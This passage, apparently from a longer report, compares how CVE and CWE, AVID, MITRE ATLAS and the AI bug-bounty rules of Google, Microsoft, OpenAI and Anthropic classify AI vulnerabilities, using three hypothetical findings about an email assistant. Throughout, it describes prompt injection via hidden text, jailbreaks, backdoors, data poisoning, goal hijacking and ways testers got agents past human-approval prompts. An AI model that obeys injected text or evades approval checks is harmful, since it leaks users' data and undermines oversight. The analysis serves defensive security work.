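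The CVE Program (2025) planned to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" in May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. The board discussed a draft on 1 October. It was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the working group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

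The programme does not appear to have published the playbook in either form, so its advice on which prompt injections should get a CVE number is not public. CNAs do have the general rules and a February 2025 CVE Program blog post on assigning numbers to AI-related vulnerabilities, which the CWE Program (2026) lists among its references on AI weaknesses. Meanwhile, the programme has been dealing with the large number of bugs that AI finds in ordinary software, and it has proposed a pilot in which AI companies would act as CNAs for bugs their models find in other people's products.

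### AI weaknesses in the CWE catalogue

Two of the three CWE entries that come up most often in connection with AI are CWE-1039 and CWE-1426. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that fail to handle subtly altered inputs, such as images with added noise that fool image classifiers. CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check a generative model's output before using it. According to Cisco, which helps lead the working group that reviews such entries, a July 2024 release added CWE-1426 and revised CWE-1039 as an AI weakness.

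CWE-1427 followed in November 2024 and is the catalogue's closest entry to prompt injection. The CWE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. This puts the fault mainly in the application, as NVIDIA would. But the entry also lists training that doesn't account for malicious inputs as a possible source, which puts some of the fault in the model.

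One of the entry's examples is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots after one of the numbers, and the chatbot writes it. The suggested fix is to reject any input that isn't a CWE number. This is a good fix for that program, but it wouldn't work for the email assistant, because a legitimate email can contain any sentence.

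The guidance for CNAs is more restrictive than the title. Under it, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from a third-party source, might need a different CWE, but the guidance does not name one. Finding A is an indirect prompt injection, so even the most obvious entry may not fit it. None of the three entries covers poisoned training data or unequal treatment of users. CWE-1427 does list offensive output as a possible consequence of an attack. The CWE Program calls the consequences "entirely contextual", and they range from racial slurs to running an attacker's code.

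The CWE catalogue is slowly adding weaknesses specific to AI. The CWE Program (2025) added an entry for insecure settings of the parameters that control a model's output, and in April 2026 it created a category for AI-specific weaknesses. Inventive HQ's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four members in that category; the whole catalogue had 956 weaknesses in October 2026. A companion category covers general software weaknesses that also occur in AI products. React2Shell's type of mistake would belong there if it occurred in a program that loads models.

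### Prompt injections that have CVE numbers

CNAs are already assigning CVEs to vulnerabilities that involve AI, without waiting for the playbook. GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track their work, has a CVE for a prompt injection that let an attacker read a private issue (an entry in a team's list of tasks and bugs). The record on GCVE, published in February 2025, lists the affected versions, beginning with 16.0, and the releases that fixed the problem, just as any other CVE record would. The vulnerability was a breach of confidentiality in GitLab, so nobody had to decide whether the model had misbehaved.

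Other records extend the definition further. In November 2026 VulnCheck, a CNA, assigned a CVE to a prompt injection in REMS, a product with a chat assistant. A logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. As in a jailbreak, the user was the attacker and got the model to ignore its rules, but the attack leaked information, so the flaw fitted the ordinary definition.

These records are hard to count. In early December 2026, 32 CVEs cited CWE-1427, and at least one seems to cite it by mistake. It describes a fault in how IBM's operating system, IBM i, calls a library, and no language model is involved. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which concerns programs that search for code in unsafe places.

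*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) does not rely on such labels. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "Adversarial AI", which covers attacks on AI itself. Some agents classified the CVEs and others criticised the classifications. The system then matched the adversarial CVEs to a NIST list of attack types.

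About 1.57 per cent of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, were related to AI. Of these, about 1,340 (1.05 per cent of the total) were supply-chain vulnerabilities and 670 (0.52 per cent) were adversarial. Adversarial disclosures increased from 2024, but several of NIST's attack types hardly appeared. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because CVE descriptions are short, and Maugeri recommends that future work also use the full advisories and more advanced models.

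The totals fit NVIDIA's view that most AI-related vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, but they can't confirm it, because the CVE list contains only vulnerabilities that CNAs agreed to number. If CNAs reject reports about models, or researchers don't submit them, the list will contain few such reports however common the problems are.

### What AVID and ATLAS record

Two other catalogues cover some of what the CVE list leaves out. One is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* describes as a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development. AVID uses "vulnerability" much more loosely than the CVE Program does. Its taxonomy covers ethics and performance as well as security, so it can include a biased model that nobody has attacked.

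MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that also serves as the CVE Program's secretariat, groups them by the attacker's goal and adds case studies of attacks. ATLAS lists prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate techniques. A security team can use ATLAS to decide what to defend against, but an entry on data poisoning doesn't show whether a model the team has downloaded is poisoned.

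Neither catalogue connects a problem in a particular product with the people who run that product, the way a CVE number does. Zafran, a security company, says researchers describe the same AI attack in different ways, which makes the attack harder to detect and repair deadlines harder to set. AVID could in principle provide common names, but makers are not required to use them.

### Numbers for findings A, B and C

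Finding A should get a CVE, with the email assistant as the affected product, because the assistant forwards private mail on a stranger's instructions and the company can change that without touching the model. In a close precedent, CVE-2024-5184, an attacker could make an AI email-analysis product leak sensitive data. If the attack works only with certain models, the company should name them in the description, as Amazon did. If the company accepts that there is a vulnerability but does not want it to have a CVE, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs do not.

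Finding B should not get a CVE as it stands. The user got past an imperfect safeguard by talking to the model, and obtained no one's data. That would change if she had found a specific bug in the safeguard. It could also change if the developer declared the jailbreak a vulnerability, because other CNAs should then normally agree. The rules also allow changes in social attitudes to create new types of vulnerability. Their example is protocols that send data unencrypted, which people used to tolerate. If CNAs came to agree that jailbreaks belong on the CVE list, the programme would have to consider changing its rules.

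Finding C cannot get a CVE under any reasonable reading of the rules, because unequal answers don't give anyone access to anything or break a security policy. AVID is the better place for it. Other researchers could cite the AVID record, but the company would not have to respond to it, and the customers who get the worse answers probably wouldn't see it.

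## How internal red teams help write the categories

The company behind the email assistant can get a CVE number for finding A, but the CVE list won't help it with findings like B and C. If it invites reports from the public, it has to decide which to accept, what to call them and whether to pay for them. Google and Microsoft both published such rules for AI in 2023. Both also had internal red teams attacking their AI products, and the attacks those teams listed look a lot like the categories in the rules.

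### From an exercise to a rule

A red team exercise can turn into a reporting rule in four steps. Suppose the email company's staff spend two weeks attacking the assistant. They hide instructions in emails, attachments and calendar invitations, coax the assistant into writing things it shouldn't, and ask it to reveal its standing instructions. They then group the successful attacks by technique, putting hidden text in emails with hidden text in attachments. Next they split each group by who gets hurt. Some hidden text makes the assistant forward a user's mail to a stranger, and some only makes it summarise mail in rhyme. Finally, the company decides to treat the forwarded mail as a security vulnerability and to take complaints about the rhymes through its ordinary feedback form.

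This sequence is a reconstruction. Google and Microsoft have published the lists at its start and end, but not an account of how a particular red-team exercise led to a particular rule.

A company's definition of red teaming affects the categories its red team produces. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, explain that at Google it generally means playing an attacker pursuing a specific goal in a specific scenario. They call the search for individual prompts that produce bad results "adversarial testing" and expect the engineers who build a product to do it. A team that always plays an attacker will naturally sort its results by what the attacker gained and from whom, and has little reason to check whether an AI assistant serves some customers worse than others.

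Microsoft uses the term "red teaming" more broadly. Its AI Red Team also acts as ordinary users and looks for stereotyping and content that glorifies violence. The team repeats its attempts because a model's answers vary.

### Google's six attack types and five categories

In July 2023, Fabian, who headed Google's red teams, and Crisp, Google's head of strategic response, described six types of attack. In a prompt attack, a phisher might add white text on a white background to an email that instructs an AI filter to classify the message as legitimate. Finding A uses the same trick for a different purpose. Training data extraction gets a model to repeat private details it has memorised. An attacker could start a sentence about a colleague's absences from work and let an email autocomplete feature finish it.

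Two of the types, backdoors and data poisoning, can achieve much the same thing. A student with access to an essay-grading model could backdoor it so that any essay containing the word "Serendipity" gets the best grade. She could instead poison the model's training data by putting the word into all the best essays. An adversarial example might be a photo with added noise that makes a website mistake the attacker for a celebrity. Exfiltration means stealing a model's file or training an imitation of the model.

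Fabian and Crisp chose these six attacks for the red team to practise because they considered them the most realistic, based on threat intelligence and Google's experience of building AI systems. The red team also tries attacks from published research on real products. So the list partly came before the exercises. Most of the examples are hypothetical or come from research papers, and Fabian and Crisp don't give the number of exercises or how often each attack worked. One reason to rely on red teams anyway is that real attacks on AI have been rare. Google Cloud points out that ordinary security defences draw on a long history of breaches, which AI doesn't have.

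On 26 October 2023 Google extended its bug bounty to attacks on generative AI. Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, wrote that the company was "taking a fresh look at how bugs should be categorized and reported" because generative AI "raises new and different concerns than traditional digital security". Their examples were unfair bias, manipulation of models, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

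Google (2023) published its criteria the same day and said that they incorporated lessons from the red team's exercises. The two lists match closely.

| July 2023 attack type | October 2023 category | Google accepted | Google refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Prompt attacks | Injections that the victim can't see and that change her account or assets; injections into tools whose responses drive decisions directly affecting victims; extraction of a hidden prompt that contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in the user's own session |
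| Training data extraction | Training data extraction | Recovery of sensitive, non-public items | Recovery of public or non-sensitive items |
| Backdooring the model; data poisoning | Manipulating models | Attacks where the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial perturbation | Reliable errors in a security control that an attacker can abuse | Errors with no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm |
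| Exfiltration | Model theft | Extraction of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights | Inexact copies, or copies of models that aren't confidential |

Google also accepted other bugs that clearly met the bounty's usual standards.

Google didn't explain why it merged backdoors and data poisoning, but Fabian and Crisp had already noted that the two can have similar effects and had used the essay-grading model to illustrate both. Defenders need the distinction to decide whether to secure the model or its training data, while someone triaging a report mostly needs to know what the attacker can now do.

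Google accepted a report of either kind of manipulation only if the model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data. It applied nearly the same test to prompt injections. In the other categories, it asked whether the extracted data was sensitive, whether the stolen model was confidential (in which case Google is the victim), and whether a wrong classification gave anyone a feasible way to harm Google or its users.

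The October criteria would accept only some of the attacks from July. The phisher's white text qualifies, because the filter's decision directly affects the person who receives the email. Fabian and Crisp also describe a student who tells a grammar checker to ignore its instructions and call her sentence correct. Her report would probably be rejected, because she has only misled a tool in her own session. The false celebrity would probably be rejected too, because a photo gallery is not really a security control. A rival's imitation model, trained on the original's answers, is out of scope because the copy is inexact. Google thought that attack realistic enough for its red team to practise, but did not want to pay outsiders to report it.

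The criteria barely cover two of the three concerns behind the "fresh look". Google explicitly excluded hallucinations and directed people to a separate channel for reporting content issues, and none of the criteria mentions bias. Finding C could qualify only as a valid "abuse issue" under the catch-all, which seems a stretch because it involves no abuse.

Some exclusions have little to do with attack techniques. Google refused to pay for issues it already knew about, as it did in the rest of the bounty, and sent copyright complaints to the content channel. It also excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that is available online. Finding B would be excluded as a jailbreak in the user's own session. If the poison recipe was already on the web, the exclusion for harmful uses that were already possible would apply too.

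The people involved are further evidence that the red team and the bounty were linked. Crisp and Keller (2023) republished the criteria in December, with two colleagues, in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*. Crisp had co-written the red team report, and one of those colleagues, Ryan Rinaldi, managed Google's abuse bounty and also worked in red teaming. This overlap makes Google's account credible, although it doesn't show which exercise led to which criterion.

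### Microsoft's first bug bar for machine learning

At Microsoft, the founder of the AI Red Team helped write the first categories. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), lists 11 ways to attack a machine-learning system and six ways one can fail without an attacker. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, and the others were at Harvard Law School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society.

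They asked whether each attack breaks an access rule in the traditional sense, and found that seven of the 11 do not. Someone who copies a model by questioning it sends the same kind of queries as any legitimate user. In one experiment they cite, researchers copied a model that judged credit risk with 1,150 queries in less than ten minutes. Triage staff who begin by asking what the attacker broke into could easily dismiss a report like that.

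Siva Kumar and colleagues tested an early version of their list of failure modes with Microsoft's security and machine-learning teams and 23 outside partners. Software developers and lawyers often treated the new failures as familiar ones, such as data theft, so the published version emphasises the differences. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating the failure modes as candidates for the CWE catalogue.

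Microsoft's "bug bar" is the set of criteria its staff use to triage security bugs. Marshall, Parikh and two colleagues, including Siva Kumar (2019), wrote a machine learning supplement to it for a working group of Aether, Microsoft's team on AI ethics. They used the 2019 taxonomy but kept only malicious behaviour that would lead to a security incident or a fix, which excluded all six accidental failures.

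The 11 attacks became nine threats. Attacks through ordinary software bugs were dropped, presumably because the main bug bar already covered them, and two attacks by malicious model suppliers were merged into one. Most of the nine are still recognisable in later schemes. One entry describes trolls who train an AI moderator to treat a certain word as abusive, so that it bans innocent users whose names match the word.

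The red team's early work also reached the public catalogues. In 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations produced a matrix of attacks on machine learning, which later became MITRE ATLAS.

### The 2023 severity classification

In August 2023, the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, introduced three categories of AI vulnerability in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. Inference manipulation means changing a model's response to a particular request, for example by prompt injection. Model manipulation means tampering with a model or its data during training. Inferential information disclosure means working out secrets from a model's answers, such as whether its training data included a certain person's record.

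Microsoft also set thresholds within the categories. Inserting a command into a prompt is a vulnerability if it makes the model do a completely different task, but inserting irrelevant text is not. For wrong answers, the researcher has to show that a clear change to a valid input consistently produces the wrong answer and that this affects security, rather than just give examples.

At Microsoft, as at Google, much depends on whether there is a victim. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the report is out of scope. Severity is higher if other users see the response or if someone uses it to make decisions that affect them. As of November 2024, Microsoft's table rated a prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if the victim needn't do anything and Important if she has to click. (Finding A could be either, depending on whether asking for a summary counts as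 doing something.) An injection that only influences the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles.

Google and Microsoft published very similar tests within three months of each other. Their red teams may have learned the same lesson independently, but it is at least as likely that both companies took the test from ordinary bug bounties, which rarely pay for attacks that harm only the attacker.

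The red team's part in Microsoft's 2023 classification is hard to establish. An author with the user name anpaverd (2023) announced the classification on the response centre's blog. The post compares the new categories with ATLAS and with lists from NIST and OWASP, a software security organisation, but doesn't mention the red team. The public evidence for a link is indirect: the classification updated a bug bar to which Siva Kumar and his co-authors had added machine learning four years earlier.

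### The red team's own vocabulary

Microsoft's AI Red Team has since tested more than 100 generative AI products. It describes each finding using a broader scheme with five parts: the system, the actor (who can be an attacker or an ordinary user), the technique, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact.

In one case study, the team tested a model that generates images from text. The testers asked for everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran the prompts many times and recorded which genders the model gave to the people in each role. This case and the three findings about the email assistant all fit the scheme easily.

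| Finding | System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's picture test | Text-to-image generator | Ordinary user | Repeated prompts that leave gender open | Bias in the model | Pictures that may reinforce gender stereotypes |
| A | Email assistant | Stranger | Hidden text in an email | Assistant obeys untrusted text and sends mail without asking | Theft of private mail |
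| B | Email assistant | The user herself | Jailbreak in small steps | Refusals that fail when a request comes in pieces | Instructions for making poison |
| C | Email assistant | Ordinary user | Normal requests | Unequal performance | Shorter and less accurate answers for one group |

The scheme can cover all four, probably because it doesn't determine whether a finding is a vulnerability. The response centre has to decide that, and its table has no row for the picture test or for finding C.

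The red team's taxonomy of failures in AI agents does cover C. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team first catalogued failures from its tests of Microsoft's own agents. Other groups in the company, including the response centre, then vetted the list, and the team interviewed outside developers to refine it. The taxonomy separates security failures, which harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. One of Microsoft's examples of a safety failure is a system that gives some users a different quality of service without being told to.

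The first version was largely a forecast. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced a second version after a year of tests on agents in real use, which had confirmed some of the predictions and falsified others. It adds seven categories:

- compromised plugins, templates or tool descriptions that carry hidden instructions
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools
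- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, such as text too small for a person to notice
- goal hijacking, in which planted instructions look like part of the task but change its aim
- trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have and another agent believes it
- contamination of a session, in which something planted early on skews the agent's later steps
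- disclosure of an agent's tools, instructions or rules for asking permission

The red team's tests are only part of the evidence for these categories. Microsoft also cites 99 CVEs from 2025 for software related to MCP, and 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. For the last two categories in the list, Microsoft describes what the red team saw. Contamination was hard to detect because no single step looked odd. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's design, which the testers could often get just by asking.

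The testers succeeded most consistently at getting past the point where an agent should ask a person for approval. They sometimes wore the person down with requests or split a dangerous action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft had predicted this failure in the first version. It describes the frequency only as "very high", without a count, and doesn't say in the announcement which predictions were false or whether it dropped any category as a result.

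The new disclosure category shows how a red team's evidence can give reason to reconsider an existing rule. In November 2024, the response centre's table listed extracting a system's hidden instructions as out of scope, however sensitive they were. Microsoft's red team now argues that such a leak is mostly embarrassing when it comes from a simple chatbot, but that when it comes from an agent, it reveals which tools an attacker could exploit. If that is right, the rule needs to distinguish between chatbots and agents.

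### Who draws the line

Red teams can show that an attack works on a real product and what damage it does, but other people usually decide what the company will do about it. According to Ray, Microsoft's red team passes an issue to a separate measurement team, which evaluates how much of a threat it is, and other specialists then deal with it. The response centre decides how to classify reports from outsiders.

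At Google, the Trust and Safety team is partly responsible for content. Royal Hansen, who runs security engineering at Google, said in *The Prompt* (Venables, 2023) that the red team had worked with Trust and Safety to prevent content abuse, and that the lines between safety and security were blurring. Three months later, Google drew a firm line between them in its bounty program. These positions are compatible, because a company can recognise that a problem belongs to both fields and still need one team to answer the report.

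The role of lawyers is less clear, and neither company's 2023 announcement mentions them. But Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School co-wrote the 2019 taxonomy, and its question about access rules matters in court as well as in triage, because laws against hacking often depend on whether access was authorised.

A company that writes the categories also decides which vulnerabilities it has to pay for. In December 2024 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a Critical vulnerability in any of its three AI categories, and nothing for a Moderate or Low one. Its severity table rated membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data) as Moderate at most. A researcher who proved that a Microsoft model revealed whether confidential records were in its training data might get public credit, but no money.

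That rating may be justified, since learning that somebody's record was in a dataset is usually less serious than reading the record. There is also a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, as the judges at DEF CON discovered within a day. But Microsoft published the ratings without the reasoning behind each one, and reserved discretion to classify anything the table didn't cover. Google gave no reasons for individual lines either. An outsider can't tell whether a particular line reflects what the red team found, what the response staff could handle or what the company was willing to spend.

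### What insiders miss

Richardson and Hansen acknowledge that outside researchers, not companies, discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities. An internal team's blind spots can affect the categories as well as the list of bugs. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) relay the criticism that in-house teams are not diverse enough, don't test blind, and favour the developer's classification of harms over one users might create.

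Their remedy is to involve the public. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with NIST in autumn 2024, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Viewers care about spoilers, but a security team would be unlikely to think of a category for them.

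Even so, the organisers had chosen the three scenarios, so the public was finding failures in categories written by others. A follow-up exercise at a security conference gave outsiders more say. Red teamers drawn from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software, then evaluated the risk categories they had been using. Kennedy and colleagues don't compare either exercise with an in-house test of the same systems, which would be the best way to find out how much insiders miss.

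The people who do this work may also have little experience or influence. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They found that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and attribute such problems partly to resistance and inertia within organisations. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women. But only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, so the study is weak evidence about established teams like Google's and Microsoft's.

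In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize most AI red teams for concentrating on the model and starting after it is built. They want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field to challenge a project from the beginning, including by asking whether it needs AI at all. They also object that most testing is in English. Microsoft's team is a partial exception, since its members speak 17 languages between them and its work on agents covers whole systems. But it tests its own employer's products, and Longpre and colleagues count freedom from that conflict of interest among the main advantages of outside evaluators.

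### A branch of cyber red teaming?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a kind of security testing. If so, it makes sense for security staff to write the categories. An attacker will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice with disclosure and with rules about what testers may do, and AI red teams mostly lack both.

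Sinha and colleagues support this with an earlier review of research on both kinds of team. None of the 69 papers on cyber red teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none reported scanning or exploiting the ordinary software around it. A test of the email assistant that followed either pattern would cover its AI component or the surrounding software, but not both.

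Sinha and colleagues don't think unfixable flaws set AI apart, because software security has them too. Spectre, for example, is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that nobody can patch in general, so the industry patches the specific exploits it knows about and adds other protections. They would do the same with AI, treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific case of it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE. Prompt injection would be the class, and finding A would be one vulnerability within it. This is a better answer than NVIDIA's to the worry that a report about a model only repeats what everyone knows.

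Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI and software are different in kind. Its supporters want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounties with their own rules. They fear that software security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are not different in kind even if the systems are, because attackers take the path of least resistance through both.

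That reply works for finding A, where the hidden text exploits the model and the software that sends the mail causes the damage. It doesn't help with finding C, which involves no attacker. Sinha and colleagues sensibly advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when a test covers social harms, but someone first has to decide that the test should cover them. At Microsoft, that happened after the security specialists began working with colleagues who were studying whether generative AI could cause harm without an attacker. The combined team brought in a linguist and a neuroscientist, among others, and began testing for biased answers as well as data theft.

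## What company reporting programmes accept and refuse

Google and Microsoft published rules for AI reports in 2023 and have since revised them. OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, maker of Claude, each run several programmes with separate rules. All four want reports of ways to access another user's data. They differ on how to handle reports about a model's output, and even on whether some leaks count as vulnerabilities.

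### Harm to another user

In October 2025 Google opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. It had previously handled AI reports through its bounty for abuse, but researchers were often unsure what that covered. Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

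Part of the trouble was the distinction between abuse risks and security vulnerabilities. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a feature worth keeping, such as the email assistant's ability to send mail, so Google adds protections around the feature. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but a researcher who has made an assistant leak a stranger's mail can't easily tell which of the two she has found.

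The new programme has eight categories. As SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes them, they cover attacks that:

- change a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- help phishers by planting web code that other users will see on a Google site, with no warning that a user wrote it
- steal a model's parameters
- manipulate a victim's AI environment in a lasting way
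- take other data out of a product
- switch on server-side features without authorisation
- put a service out of action persistently

Google labels two of the categories S and six of them A, presumably for security and abuse, but has combined the rewards for both in a single table. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest amount under either label, so a researcher no longer risks losing money by choosing the wrong one.

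Most of the 2023 categories were types of attack. Nearly all the new ones are effects, and only model theft remains a separate category. This may be why the press disagreed about prompt injection, which SecurityWeek listed as excluded by Google and TechRadar listed as covered. Both reports make sense if Google pays for the effect rather than the technique. An injection that only makes a chatbot say something odd would be a content issue, while one that deletes the victim's files would belong in the first category.

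Microsoft still names attack techniques in its AI bug bar, but it rates severity by what the attacker gains. The current version keeps two of the three classes from 2023. In the inference manipulation class, prompt injections and subtly altered inputs get the same ratings. Either is rated Critical or Important if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf, depending on whether the user has to click.

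In the other class, inferential information disclosure, severity depends on how confidential the information is. Microsoft rates reconstructing training records as Important if the records are confidential, Moderate if they are for general business use, and Low if they are public. Extracting a confidential model's architecture or weights is Critical, so Microsoft rates the loss of its own model above the loss of confidential training records, perhaps because a thief gets the whole model but usually only a few of the records.

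The current tables have no rows for the third class, model manipulation, so anyone who reports a poisoned dataset now has to rely on Microsoft's general right to classify whatever the tables leave out.

OpenAI divides reports between two public bounties. Its Security Bug Bounty takes conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way to reach data or functions beyond one's permissions. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It accepts three main kinds of report:

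- harmful behaviour by agents, including cases where an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak private information
- exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information
- ways around the controls on accounts, such as evading a ban or getting past checks meant to stop automated use

Staff from both bounties triage the reports and can move a report from one bounty to the other, depending on its scope and which team is responsible. Researchers don't have to pick the right bounty, but at OpenAI, which bounty a report falls under can affect the reward, because the two pay very different amounts.

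Google and Microsoft treat finding A, an email that makes an assistant forward private mail, as a security problem, while OpenAI lists it under safety. Yet OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality of its systems and data, and this attack harms confidentiality. A finding like A could plausibly get a CVE number as a security vulnerability and a reward as a safety issue.

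Anthropic limits its public bounty to weaknesses in its infrastructure and code. In May 2026 it closed its older disclosure programme and directed all new reports to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Whether a report qualifies often depends on what the user has allowed. Claude Code, a programming agent, normally prompts the user for approval before running a command. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass that prompt, though it is working on a general fix and expects to close many of them as duplicates. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without approval and other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability.

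Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation, similar to the change to OLMo's model card. The payment at least rewards the reporter for useful work.

### Where complaints about content go

Google encourages people to report jailbreaks and other content issues through each product's feedback tools. It doesn't think a reward programme is the right format for them, because the programme exists to bring in security and abuse reports and to reward them promptly. That purpose doesn't explain why the programme couldn't also pay for other kinds of report.

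Google has a better practical argument. It wants reports about content to include the model, the context and other technical details, which a feedback tool inside the product can readily collect. This suits someone reporting one bad answer, but not someone reporting finding C, which no single answer can show.

Microsoft is the most open of the four. Alongside its vulnerability tables, it lists 11 kinds of content issue, including false information, hate speech, offensive language and help with chemical or biological weapons. Its response centre takes reports on all of them except child sexual abuse material, which people must report through other channels. The fairness entry covers reduced quality of service for people in particular demographic groups, which describes finding C almost exactly.

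Microsoft does not assign severity ratings to content issues. It classes them as in or out of scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the model's response was and whether the information was already available. Microsoft calls this "an emerging space" and expects its list of content issues to change. For now, outsiders can't tell from the list whether Microsoft would treat bias as more urgent than profanity.

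OpenAI excludes ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition relies on an assumption from software disclosure, that the developer can do something specific about the problem. A developer could add a confirmation step to an agent in a week, but making a model treat two groups equally may take several rounds of training, with no obvious point at which the problem is fixed.

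Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company asks people to report these to a separate email address, with enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem.

### The exception for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay well for universal jailbreaks that get past the safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Researchers have to apply to join the programmes that offer these rewards.

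In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the latest safeguards. They try to get past the Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

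OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its biology bounty for GPT-5.5 would become a continuing private programme for its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and may give smaller awards for partial success. Researchers have to defeat a challenge that OpenAI sets in advance.

Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that problems with a model's security don't suit bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That is true of the model, but the biology programmes mostly test the safeguards around it. If researchers get past a classifier, the company can retrain it on their prompts without rebuilding the model.

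The fixed challenge also makes these reports much easier to judge than the single jailbreaks at DEF CON. Both sides know beforehand which questions the model must not answer, and a jailbreak that gets the model to answer only one of them doesn't earn the full reward. The potential harm is great enough to justify paying expert graders.

Anthropic extended the exception slightly in May 2025, when it began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It has since opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

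Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement for their biology programmes. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has dealt with it. In its public bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. The stricter rule is reasonable for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it leaves outsiders with little way to check how often the safeguards fail.

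### Findings A, B and C in each programme

If each company sold the email assistant, its rules would probably lead to these results.

| Programme | A: hidden text makes the assistant forward private mail | B: user gets instructions for making a poison | C: one group gets worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Accepted as a leak of sensitive information | Refused as a jailbreak; goes to in-product feedback | Refused as a content issue; goes to in-product feedback |
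| Microsoft AI bug bar | Accepted as prompt injection, Critical or Important | Content issue; in scope if the instructions aren't readily available | Content issue under fairness; no severity rating |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Possible, if staff move it from the safety bounty | Refused | Refused |
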